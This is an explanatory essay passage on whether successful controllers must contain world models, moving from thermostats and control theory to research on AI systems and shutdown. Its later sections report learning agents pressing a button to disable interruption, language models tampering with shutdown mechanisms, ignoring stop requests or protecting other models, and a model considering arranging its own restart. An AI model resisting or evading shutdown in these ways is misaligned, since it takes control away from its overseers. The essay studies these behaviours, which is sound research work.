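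A bigger problem is that Conant and Ashby's definition of a model includes any fixed response to each event, even if the response is the same every time. A house in a deep cave, where it is always 10 °C, can run its heater at one constant output whatever the weather is above ground. By this definition, the heater is a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a house that is always at 5 °C has an entropy of zero.

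The theorem also doesn't separate feedback control from action in advance, so a thermostat counts as a model too. Conant and Ashby cared about the difference, though, and they call correction after an error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example of acting in advance is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. As in people, the skin senses the cold first, and the cow's brain temperature rises without falling beforehand.

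In Wentworth's proposed repair, the regulator sees some evidence about the system, stores a summary of it, and only then learns which of many possible tasks it has to perform. If it does as well as possible on a wide enough range of tasks and stores no more than it needs, the summary has to match the probabilities of the system's possible states given the evidence. This model is much more substantial because the regulator has to succeed at many tasks.

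### A copy of the disturbance

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes its classical form, which applies when the system and the process generating the disturbance are both linear and have properties that don't change over time. In a linear system, responses scale and add in the same way as their causes. If the controller eliminates the error in the long run, and would still do so if the system differed slightly from its design, then the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

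Integral control is the simplest example. When the outdoor temperature settles at a new value, the disturbance stays constant. The running total of past errors also stays constant when the error is zero, so it is the required copy of the process behind the disturbance. A steady fall of 1 °C per hour left the house 0.1 °C too cold because one running total can't copy a steady change. A second total, which adds up the first, would remove that error.

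If the outdoor temperature swings by 5 °C either side of 10 °C every day, the same integral controller (kp = 2, ki = 1) leaves the room swinging by about 0.12 °C either side of 20 °C. To remove the swing, the controller needs a part that oscillates by itself once every 24 hours, with the error adjusting its size and timing. Once the error is zero, the heater's output still has to rise and fall even though the controller has no error to respond to, so the rhythm has to come from inside the controller.

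This result gives a much better reason to infer a model than the good regulator theorem does, but its conditions are strict. It does not apply to a controller that leaves an error of 0.12 °C, even though nobody in the room would notice an error that small. Ruffini adds that no complete equivalent exists for nonlinear systems without extra assumptions.

The copy is also limited, because it continues the rhythm of the weather but does not predict what would happen if the heater ran differently. When a cold front breaks that rhythm, the controller continues the old one until errors correct it. A bacterium that adapts perfectly to any constant nutrient level contains a copy in the same sense, but it copies only the fact that a constant level stays constant.

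In 2025 Manuel Baltieri and colleagues restated the principle in terms of beliefs. They treated the controller's internal state as a set of states its environment might be in, and required this set to change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Their version still needs a controller that can observe the whole system it controls, which few animals or robots can do.

### Beliefs that an observer can always find

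*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement. In its setup, the agent's internal state determines its action, the action changes the environment, and the environment sends back a sensor reading that changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a good set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a regulating set, which the system never leaves once inside.

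A toy thermostat illustrates the role of beliefs. Suppose the room's temperature is always a whole number, and each hour it rises by 1 °C if the heater is on and falls by 1 °C if it is off. A sensor then detects whether the room is below 20 °C. If so, the thermostat turns the heater on for the next hour. Otherwise, it turns the heater off. The good set contains every combination of temperature and heater setting in which the room is between 18 and 22 °C.

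If the house starts at 20 °C with the heater off, it alternates forever between "off at 20" and "on at 19". These two combinations form a regulating set, so an observer can treat the "off" state as the belief that the house is at 20 °C and the "on" state as the belief that it is at 19 °C. The beliefs also change correctly. Someone who knew the house was at 20 °C with the heater off would expect 19 °C an hour later, and by then the thermostat is in its "on" state.

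Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs to every good regulator. For each state of the agent, the observer takes the agent's belief to be the set of all environment states paired with it in the regulating set. Because the system never leaves the regulating set, the next state of the environment is always in the agent's next belief. Every state in the belief is also good, so the observer can say that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied.

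But the belief depends on which regulating set the observer picks. The same thermostat has a larger regulating set, with the heater on at 18 to 21 °C or off at 19 to 22 °C. With this set, the "on" state means only that the room is between 18 and 21 °C. The observer also chooses what to treat as the agent and what its goal is. Virgo and colleagues think that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent.

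Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as their example of a good regulator with a trivial model. It has only one state, so the belief they attribute to it never changes. That belief is that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, which is true as long as the doorstop holds the door. The house with the jammed heater has a trivial model for the same reason. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in, and whose beliefs therefore depend heavily on what happens. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

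We can therefore always infer a model in this sense from good steering, but we learn very little by doing so, because the same inference is just as valid for a ball in a bowl.

The theorem also doesn't cover surprises. For example, when the thermostat with the smaller regulating set has its heater on, the room should go from 19 to 20 °C, and the sensor should report that it is no longer below 20 °C. If someone opens a window and the room stays at 19 °C, the sensor reports that it is still below 20 °C, which the thermostat's supposed belief had ruled out. No possibilities remain, and the rule for updating then permits any belief. So the judge cannot use this theorem and a perfect record of regulation to infer what the agent would do after an unexpected event.

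### Shared information

Ruffini proposes a version that measures regulation by simplicity, so it does not depend on linearity or on a list of good outcomes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. An hourly record that reads 20 °C every time has very low complexity, while one that follows gusty weather has high complexity. A regulator is good if the record is less complex with it than without it.

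Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs as well. R contains a model of W if knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter, and M is the number of bits saved. His theorem limits how probable a particular pair of world and regulator is, given the record x:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

C is a constant, and the calculation assumes that shorter programs are more probable. If M is 20 bits less than Δ, the limit is about a million times lower than if M equals Δ.

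A garden tap shows why this is weaker than it looks. The record of a turbulent flow from the open tap might have a complexity of a thousand bits, while the record with the tap closed is all zeros, so Δ is close to a thousand. But M can't be larger than the length of the regulator's description, and "keep the tap closed" is very short. The formula gives this pair a tiny probability mainly because it assumes that complex flows are rare. Once we have watched the tap running, we know that this flow is complex, so its rarity is no longer a reason to doubt that a simple tap is controlling it.

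Shared information is also hard to measure, because no program can calculate K for every record. In practice, researchers have to estimate it with data-compression software.

### What success at many goals reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many outcomes, like Wentworth's repaired regulator and unlike a thermostat, which maintains only one. This result comes closest to letting the judge infer a model like a planner's.

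The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from a state s to a next state s′ with a probability P that never changes. Richens and colleagues call the table of these probabilities a world model, and a planner could use it to compare actions.

A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a chain, which the agent must complete in order, or into a choice between alternative chains. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

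If an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, its choices alone are enough to produce an estimate P̂ of every probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, a judge offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose a boiler lights on 30 per cent of attempts. For each choice, the judge sets a goal that the agent can achieve either by pressing a green button and then seeing the boiler light at most k times in ten attempts, or by pressing a red button and then seeing it light more than k times. The agent can't make the boiler more reliable, so its best strategy is to choose the more probable alternative. The boiler has a 38 per cent chance of lighting at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of lighting at most three times. A perfect agent therefore presses red when k is 2 and green when k is 3. The judge learns from this switch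 that the boiler lights about three times in ten.

An imperfect agent may pick the worse alternative when the two are close, which makes the switching point less exact. More attempts reduce this imprecision. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so a goal of depth 51 covers 25 attempts. The table gives the largest possible error for three probabilities.

| True probability P | Depth 51, δ = 0.1 | Depth 1,001, δ = 0.1 | Depth 1,001, δ = 0.9 |
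|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The last column is for an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. Even so, the judge can estimate common events quite accurately if the goals are long enough. Rare events are harder to estimate. At depth 51, the error for an event with a probability of 0.01 could be up to 0.02, twice the probability.

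By contrast, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it is perfect. Richens and colleagues prove this using an environment where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't narrow them down. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is best, not how probable each result is. An on-off thermostat is similar, since its design needs to reflect only the fact that the heater warms the room.

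### What the experiment and the proof leave open

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in an invented environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked reasonably well.

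However, each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the claim, that agents without an explicit model end up with the same information. The evidence for that part is the proof.

The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show the agent uses that information, for planning or anything else. A machine could look up its actions in an enormous printed table that listed the best action for every goal and every history. It would meet the theorem's standard, and a judge could recover the probabilities from it, but the machine would never predict anything, because whoever compiled the table had already done the predicting. The barometer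 rule for the heated house is a one-line version of such a table.

This objection weakens somewhat as the number of goals grows, because a complete table soon becomes too large for any real system to store. A compact system that handles all the goals has to work out its actions, and using a model is an obvious way to do so. But this practical argument isn't part of the theorem. To find out whether a particular agent looks ahead, an analyst still needs the behavioural tests and the changes to internal activity that researchers used on the Sokoban network.

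To estimate a probability, the judge also has to give the agent new goals and see how its first action changes. A record of good steering is not nearly enough, because watching one house stay warm, even for a hundred winters, covers only one goal.

With slightly different assumptions, the same procedure can find mistaken beliefs. If the agent does well according to its own model, which may be wrong, the judge recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. For example, an agent that wrongly thought the boiler lit half the time would switch buttons at a higher number.

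### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that do, provided they fail less than half the time. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the green and red buttons by tossing a coin, so its choices would carry no information.

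The guarantee for agents that act at random is weaker. With 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, as in the first column of the table, the possible error rises from 0.11 to about 0.19 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, it rises from 0.021 to about 0.087, almost nine times P.

Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that can't see the full state. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, success at these goals still requires the right probabilities. The goals have no time limit, and an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the boiler again, so only the first choice, between green and red, takes any knowledge. The agent may also achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick, and that it does fail in general if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state.

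Another theorem in the same paper needs much simpler goals. In the original proof, "at most k times in 25" covers a huge number of alternative sequences. Cifuentes needs only two at a time, such as "the boiler lights at the first attempt" and "the boiler fails s times in a row". If the boiler lights 30 per cent of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 34 per cent, and of four, 24 per cent. A perfect agent prefers the failures when s is 3 and the success when s is 4. From these two choices, the judge learns that the boiler's probability of lighting is between 0.276 and 0.318. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

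### New goals and new conditions

All of these results assume that the environment stays the same while the goals change. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied the opposite case and proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the air pressure and a barometer's needle always fall in the same hour. A table of probabilities shows that they fall together, but not which one moves the other. As long as nothing interferes with the barometer, the table is enough for pursuing any goal. If someone puts the barometer in a box and pumps out the air, an agent also needs to know that the needle follows the pressure. Otherwise it might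 expect a cold front and heat the house unnecessarily.

Many threats, such as a broken sensor or a blocked flue, change the effects of an agent's actions. An agent may therefore do very well at a wide range of goals and still handle such a threat badly.

### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that a robot does not need an internal model because it can use the world itself as the model. He built robots with layers of simple control that linked sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it toward places it could see in the distance. Such a robot can look to see where a chair is, so it does not consult a stored map.

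Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who hoped to avoid the difficulty of learning an accurate model of a complicated world. If they are right, a designer can leave out an explicit model, but an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long goals must still learn the information that model would have contained, because its choices would contain it too.

Brooks still has a good case for robots with few goals or only immediate ones. The result about immediate outcomes supports him, and so do the trivial models in the work of Virgo and colleagues, who wanted to account for simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Brooks could also reply that information a clever judge can extract from a robot's choices is different from a representation the robot uses. No real robot in an ordinary house comes close to the theorem's standard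 for long chains of goals. Richens and colleagues accept that where nobody can learn an accurate model, an agent will have to keep learning as it acts.

Looking at the world is of limited use for acting against future threats, though. A robot can see whether the door is open, but it can't see next week's interruption to the gas supply.

### Rare and irreversible dangers

Even if a judge established that an agent meets the standard of Richens and colleagues, the agent might not know about the dangers around it. One reason is that the standard allows some failures. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a safe route or by one with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that spoils the goal. If it ignores the danger and takes the second route, it succeeds 99 per cent as often as the best possible agent, well within a failure rate of 0.1. It would break the standard only if its goal led it along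 the dangerous route at least eleven times.

The choices in the original proof can hide a rare danger for even longer. In fewer than 69 attempts, an event with a probability of 1 per cent is more likely not to happen than to happen. A perfect agent that knows about the event therefore makes the same choices as one that thinks it impossible, and the judge's procedure estimates the event's probability as zero. The two agents' choices don't differ until goals reach a depth of 139.

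The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is even more restrictive. To estimate a probability, the judge asks how often something would happen in many attempts, so the agent has to be able to return and try again. It can do this after a boiler fails to light, but not after one explodes. The assumption rules out death, a house burning down, and a ball leaving a bowl with nobody to put it back. Cifuentes keeps this assumption in all of his extensions.

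Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how rich mental models evolved. An animal that had to solve such tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would have to meet the theorem's standard and therefore learn a model. This may well be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and an animal that dies can't return to an earlier state.

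For irreversible dangers, it might work for the judge to offer the agent a choice between one risky step and a lottery ticket with known odds, and find the odds at which it switches to the ticket. With a failure rate of 0.1, however, an agent facing a 1 per cent danger could switch at any odds above about 89 per cent. An agent facing a 10 per cent danger could switch at the same odds, so the judge might not be able to tell them apart. The judge would need either a much more reliable agent or a goal that exposed it to the danger repeatedly, which is impossible if the first accident prevents any further attempts. The theorems apply even less to threats that end the controller, because they assume an agent that goes on choosing actions at every step.

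## Judging whether a system can foresee threats to itself

Suppose the heater, the thermostat and the planner in the heated house all run on mains electricity. A cold front threatens the outcome, because it cools the rooms while the controller keeps working. A power cut threatens the controller itself by shutting it down, at least for a while. The weather stays the same, and the rooms cool only because nothing is heating them.

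### Four hours without power

If the power fails for four hours when it is 10 °C outdoors, the house cools exactly as it did during the four-hour front at −15 °C. During the front, the heater at full power could hold the house only 25 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so the rooms drifted toward 10 °C. With no heating on a 10 °C day, they do the same. A house that starts at 20 °C again falls to 16.7 °C, and one that starts at 22 °C falls to 18.04 °C.

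An owner who keeps the thermostat at 22 °C all winter therefore gets through both the front and the power cut. The barometer rule works only against the front. A power cut does not lower the air pressure, so the rule is not triggered and the room falls to 16.7 °C.

A planner can prepare for the power cut as it did for the interrupted gas supply, if someone tells it when the cut will happen and its model includes the power supply. It has to start heating at full power 1.4 hours beforehand.

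Heating early protects the rooms while the planner is off, but it doesn't keep the planner running. If the planner could also charge a backup battery, it might do that instead, which would protect the planner itself. The difference matters to anyone who may need to switch a system off, because a system that only puts its work in order before a shutdown is still easy to shut down.

### What a planner needs in order to act

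Besides information about the threat, a planner has to meet four conditions before it will act against the loss of its own controller:

1. Its model includes the controller's own parts or supply.
2. Losing them makes the predicted outcome worse, by whatever standard the planner uses.
3. Its horizon reaches the harm.
4. Some action open to it would change what happens.

The table shows one planner that meets all four criteria and others that each fail one. All of them have been told about the four-hour cut.

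| Planner | Coldest temperature it takes into account | What it does | Coldest temperature in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four conditions | 16.7 °C, if it does nothing | Heats at full power from 1.4 hours before | 18.0 °C |
| Has no power supply in its model | 20.0 °C | Nothing | 16.7 °C |
| Has an aim that covers only the hours before the cut | 20.0 °C | Nothing | 16.7 °C |
| Predicts one hour ahead | 19.0 °C | Nothing | 16.7 °C |
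| May not heat the room above 20 °C | 16.7 °C | Nothing that helps | 16.7 °C |

Four of these houses have the same temperature record, although one of the planners foresaw the whole event. Someone who sees a system do nothing before a shutdown therefore can't tell which condition it fails. This matters because some of the conditions are easy to change. If the owner lifts the limit of 20 °C, the last planner in the table will prepare for the next cut with no change to its model.

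A model can also include the controller only in part. Suppose the planner's model includes the heater losing power, but not the planner itself losing power and staying off until someone presses a button. The planner prepares correctly for the outage, and the room is at 18 °C when the power returns. It had predicted that the heater would then warm the room to 20 °C in about an hour and a quarter. But the planner stays off, so the heater doesn't start, and four hours later the room is at 15.4 °C. A planner whose model included its own restart could have asked the resident to press the button.

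The second condition can fail even when a planner has a complete model. A two-hour cut would leave the room at 18.2 °C, so the planner has no reason to prepare for it.

### Protection that needs no model of the controller

Systems at lower grades can also protect their controllers. A plain thermostat can't correct the loss of its own power because it needs that power to act, but a second loop can restore it. In a hospital, for example, a relay starts a generator when the mains voltage drops. The relay is a feedback controller, and the power supply is the variable it controls.

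A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low. It does not need to predict that the floor will stay dirty if the battery runs out. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall uses this example in an article that the Romanian news site Digi24 reported on in *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*. He notes that nobody sees the behaviour as a threat, because the designers built it in.

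Evolved reflexes protect an animal's brain along with the rest of its body, without any model of either. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had said that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns. Marshall replies that natural selection is a historical process in which traits that help survival become more common. It favoured rabbits that run from foxes, but it doesn't instruct any individual rabbit to stay alive. Because the reflex responds only to certain cues, a rabbit that bolts from a fox may eat calmly beside a syringe of anaesthetic, which would disable its brain just as surely.

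### Learning to avoid an off switch

A system that learns from reward can come to protect its controller even if no ancestor or designer met the threat, but it has to experience the threat first. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of this built at DeepMind. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a tile where, half of the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the episode ends. A detour takes the agent over a button that disables the interruption.

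In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an uninterrupted agent scores 42 on the direct route, and an agent that makes the detour scores 38. An agent that freezes goes on losing points and ends at −100. With a 50 per cent chance of interruption, the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29, compared with 38 for the detour. If p is the chance of an interruption, the detour has the higher average score when 42 − 142p is below 38, or when p is above about 2.8 per cent.

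Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they judged agents by a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route scores four points higher. They trained two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, but only after the team changed its code slightly so that it learned from the action the interruption had forced instead of the one it had tried to take.

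Nothing in the result suggests that A2C foresaw the interruption, although its behaviour looks like self-protection. The program was frozen and restarted over many episodes, and its behaviour shifted toward whatever had scored well. It could not have learned anything from a permanent interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already explained why two learning programs might differ in this way. Many such programs store an estimate Q of the reward that will follow each action in each state. After an action that earns a reward r and leads to a new state, they move the estimate toward a target. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

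Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the new state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in the new state)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. If an operator forces an action on the agent in the new state, that action enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and two states, which can be pictured as rooms. In the near room, the agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying or 1 by going to the far room. In the far room it also earns 1 per step, unless an operator interrupts and forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, going to the far room is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying put is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half of the time, going to the far room is worth at most 1.75, so a Sarsa learner ends up staying in the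 near room, where nobody interrupts it. A Q-learning agent still values going to the far room at 2 and keeps going there.

Sarsa needs only a small change so that, when an operator forces an action, the program learns from the action it would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, and offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that accepts correction.

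These learners fail the second condition from the house example by design, because interruptions leave their estimates unchanged. The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired version of Sarsa assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, which also rules out irreversible loss. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning method can be repaired easily.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open the case closest to the power cut, an interruption that the operator announces in advance. The agent should not resist, but it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm, which the paper says "may require a completely different solution". For example, suppose the owner of the house scores every hour without power as if the room were at 20 °C, so that a cut doesn't lower the planner's score. The planner then has no reason to protect its power supply,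 but it also has no reason to heat the house beforehand, and the real room falls to 16.7 °C.

### Whether self-protection follows from having a goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on. A robot built only to play chess can't win games while it is off. Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that can't fetch coffee if someone has turned it off. The general claim is known as instrumental convergence. As *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes it, certain aims, such as self-preservation, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents that reason well about how to reach their goals are likely by default to pursue them.

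Yudkowsky puts more weight on how a system chooses actions than on its goals. A system that picks actions by their predicted consequences doesn't need a drive to survive in order to protect itself. Whenever it predicts that being switched off leads to a worse result, it will give a lower rating to actions that get it switched off, just as the planner in the house gives a lower rating to starting the heating late. If a battery were available, that planner might charge it although nobody had asked it to stay on, because it predicts a cold room without the battery. On this view, designers who don't want a system to protect itself have to do something to prevent it.

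A critic can accept all of this and still say that the conclusion depends on the system's goal, the effort needed to avoid the threat, and what the system's model includes. A planner that has to keep the house warm only until six o'clock loses nothing in a power cut at seven. In the gridworld, the detour is not worth making if interruptions are rare enough. The model also has to include the controller, and the models in most heating systems do not.

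In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea some mathematical support by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. An agent that has been switched off has no options. However, "most" depends on how one counts reward functions, and training does not pick goals at random. The philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts that the convergence claim contains some truth, but thinks it may predict little about a particular agent, because one can't always tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its goals.

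Russell thinks an agent's incentive to disable its off switch depends on what it believes about its goal. In the off-switch game, which he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is unsure whether people want what it is about to do. Suppose its action is worth 10 to them with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting a person decide is worth 6 on average if the person is always right, because the result is 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The robot therefore gains by leaving the switch alone. The gain disappears if the robot is already certain that its action is good, or if the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time.

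The critics seem right that having a goal is not enough, since every planner in the table had one. But the details they point to give less protection when the system is more general. An agent with a long-running project, a model that covers the computers it runs on, and many possible actions will meet the four conditions much more often than a heating planner does. When it meets them, the argument from predicted consequences applies if the agent chooses its actions by their predicted consequences. Only experiments can show whether a trained system chooses this way.

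### Language models and the unfinished task

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. OpenAI's o3 did this often, and sometimes even when its instructions had told it to allow the shutdown.

A model that acts to prevent its shutdown could be showing foresight, because predicting that the shutdown will stop it from finishing a task gives it a reason to act. But it could also be acting from habit, which requires no prediction about the shutdown. Training rewards models for completing tasks, and this could lead them to continue whatever is unfinished, much as heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

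Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, repeated the experiment at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter measure than Palisade's. The model complied immediately in 7 per cent of 1,000 episodes when the instructions did not mention a shutdown, and 84 per cent of the time when they included an instruction to allow one. It complied immediately every time when the instructions clearly gave allowing the shutdown priority over the task, even when the team added that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions stopped o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, from interfering. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

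Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the model's interference with shutdown better than a survival drive does. They also found that its written reasoning often included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. They provide good evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, at least in this environment, but much less evidence about foresight. A planner whose only goal was to complete its task would also stop interfering once the task was done, and would allow the shutdown if its instructions ranked that above the task.

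One reader of the post wrote that working out that shutdown would prevent the task is exactly the reasoning that instrumental convergence describes, even if an explicit instruction can override it. Someone replied that a model that adopts whatever goal its instructions give it is much easier to control than one with its own goal that persists across situations. That difference matters for safety, but both kinds of model could foresee a shutdown.

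The 100 per cent result may be less clear-cut than it seems. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some interference remained. However, when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording, they found it less effective than their own.

*Instrumental Choices* comes closer to separating the explanations, because it varies whether misbehaving would help. Ten models worked on seven realistic computer tasks, some of which involved a coming shutdown, and each task offered a shortcut. Of the 1,680 runs, 5.1 per cent used a shortcut of the kind being studied. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the rate was about 8 per cent if it was useful for the task and below 1 per cent if it was not. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference.

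Whether a shortcut is useful affects whether the system takes it. This is consistent with planning, but also with a trained habit of doing whatever gets past an obstacle, since a useless shortcut would not get past it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that behaviour alone does not reveal a motive, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second set and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions of real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on the second set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

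The models' stated reasons often concerned the unfinished task. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked for a delay, because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In another test, it took a budget warning that also told it to stop as a reason to work faster. That mistake looks more like a habit of finishing than a considered judgement about being shut down. On one set of tasks, failures to comply became more common toward the end of the recording. Either explanation could account for this, since the urge to finish may be strongest near the end, when a planner would also have the most completed work to lose.

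A model that ignores a stop request may doubt the request's authority, and may be doing what its operator would want. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent. In a separate test, they planted 32 false stop requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Fable 5 stopped for one.

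Other experiments suggest that models may act to prevent a shutdown for reasons unrelated to their own task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of a different model. Gemini 3 Flash did this in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with the other model, and according to the researcher Dawn Song, the prompts did not stress any goal. A model's need to stay on to finish its own task doesn't fully explain why it would protect another model. It may have learned a pattern of loyalty from human writing.

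These tests can show little about acting in advance, because the shutdown is already imminent when the model first responds. Biyani and colleagues note that a model that had dissuaded its operator from ever asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly criticizes two earlier studies of self-preservation. Both used acute crises, and neither tested prevention over a long period. Together, they can't distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns that the scenarios triggered.

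The case most like the power cut occurred outside a test. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启*, an October 2026 report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed OpenAI's account of a model that assisted its researchers. The model read a workplace conversation and learned that a system update would shut down its running copy. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it updated its settings and completed the move to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this was not misalignment, but that a model that thinks about shutdowns and prepares for them could make other incidents more serious.

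If the account is accurate, the model acted in advance on information about the loss of its own controller, and it weighed at least two courses of action. It also noticed the missing key, a detail specific to this shutdown. A general habit of writing handover notes would not explain that, but a habit of checking that everything is in place before a system migration might, and the models were trained on many accounts of people doing this. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the episode, changing one detail at a time. For example, they could tell the model that another copy will take over its work without a break, and see whether it still prepares.
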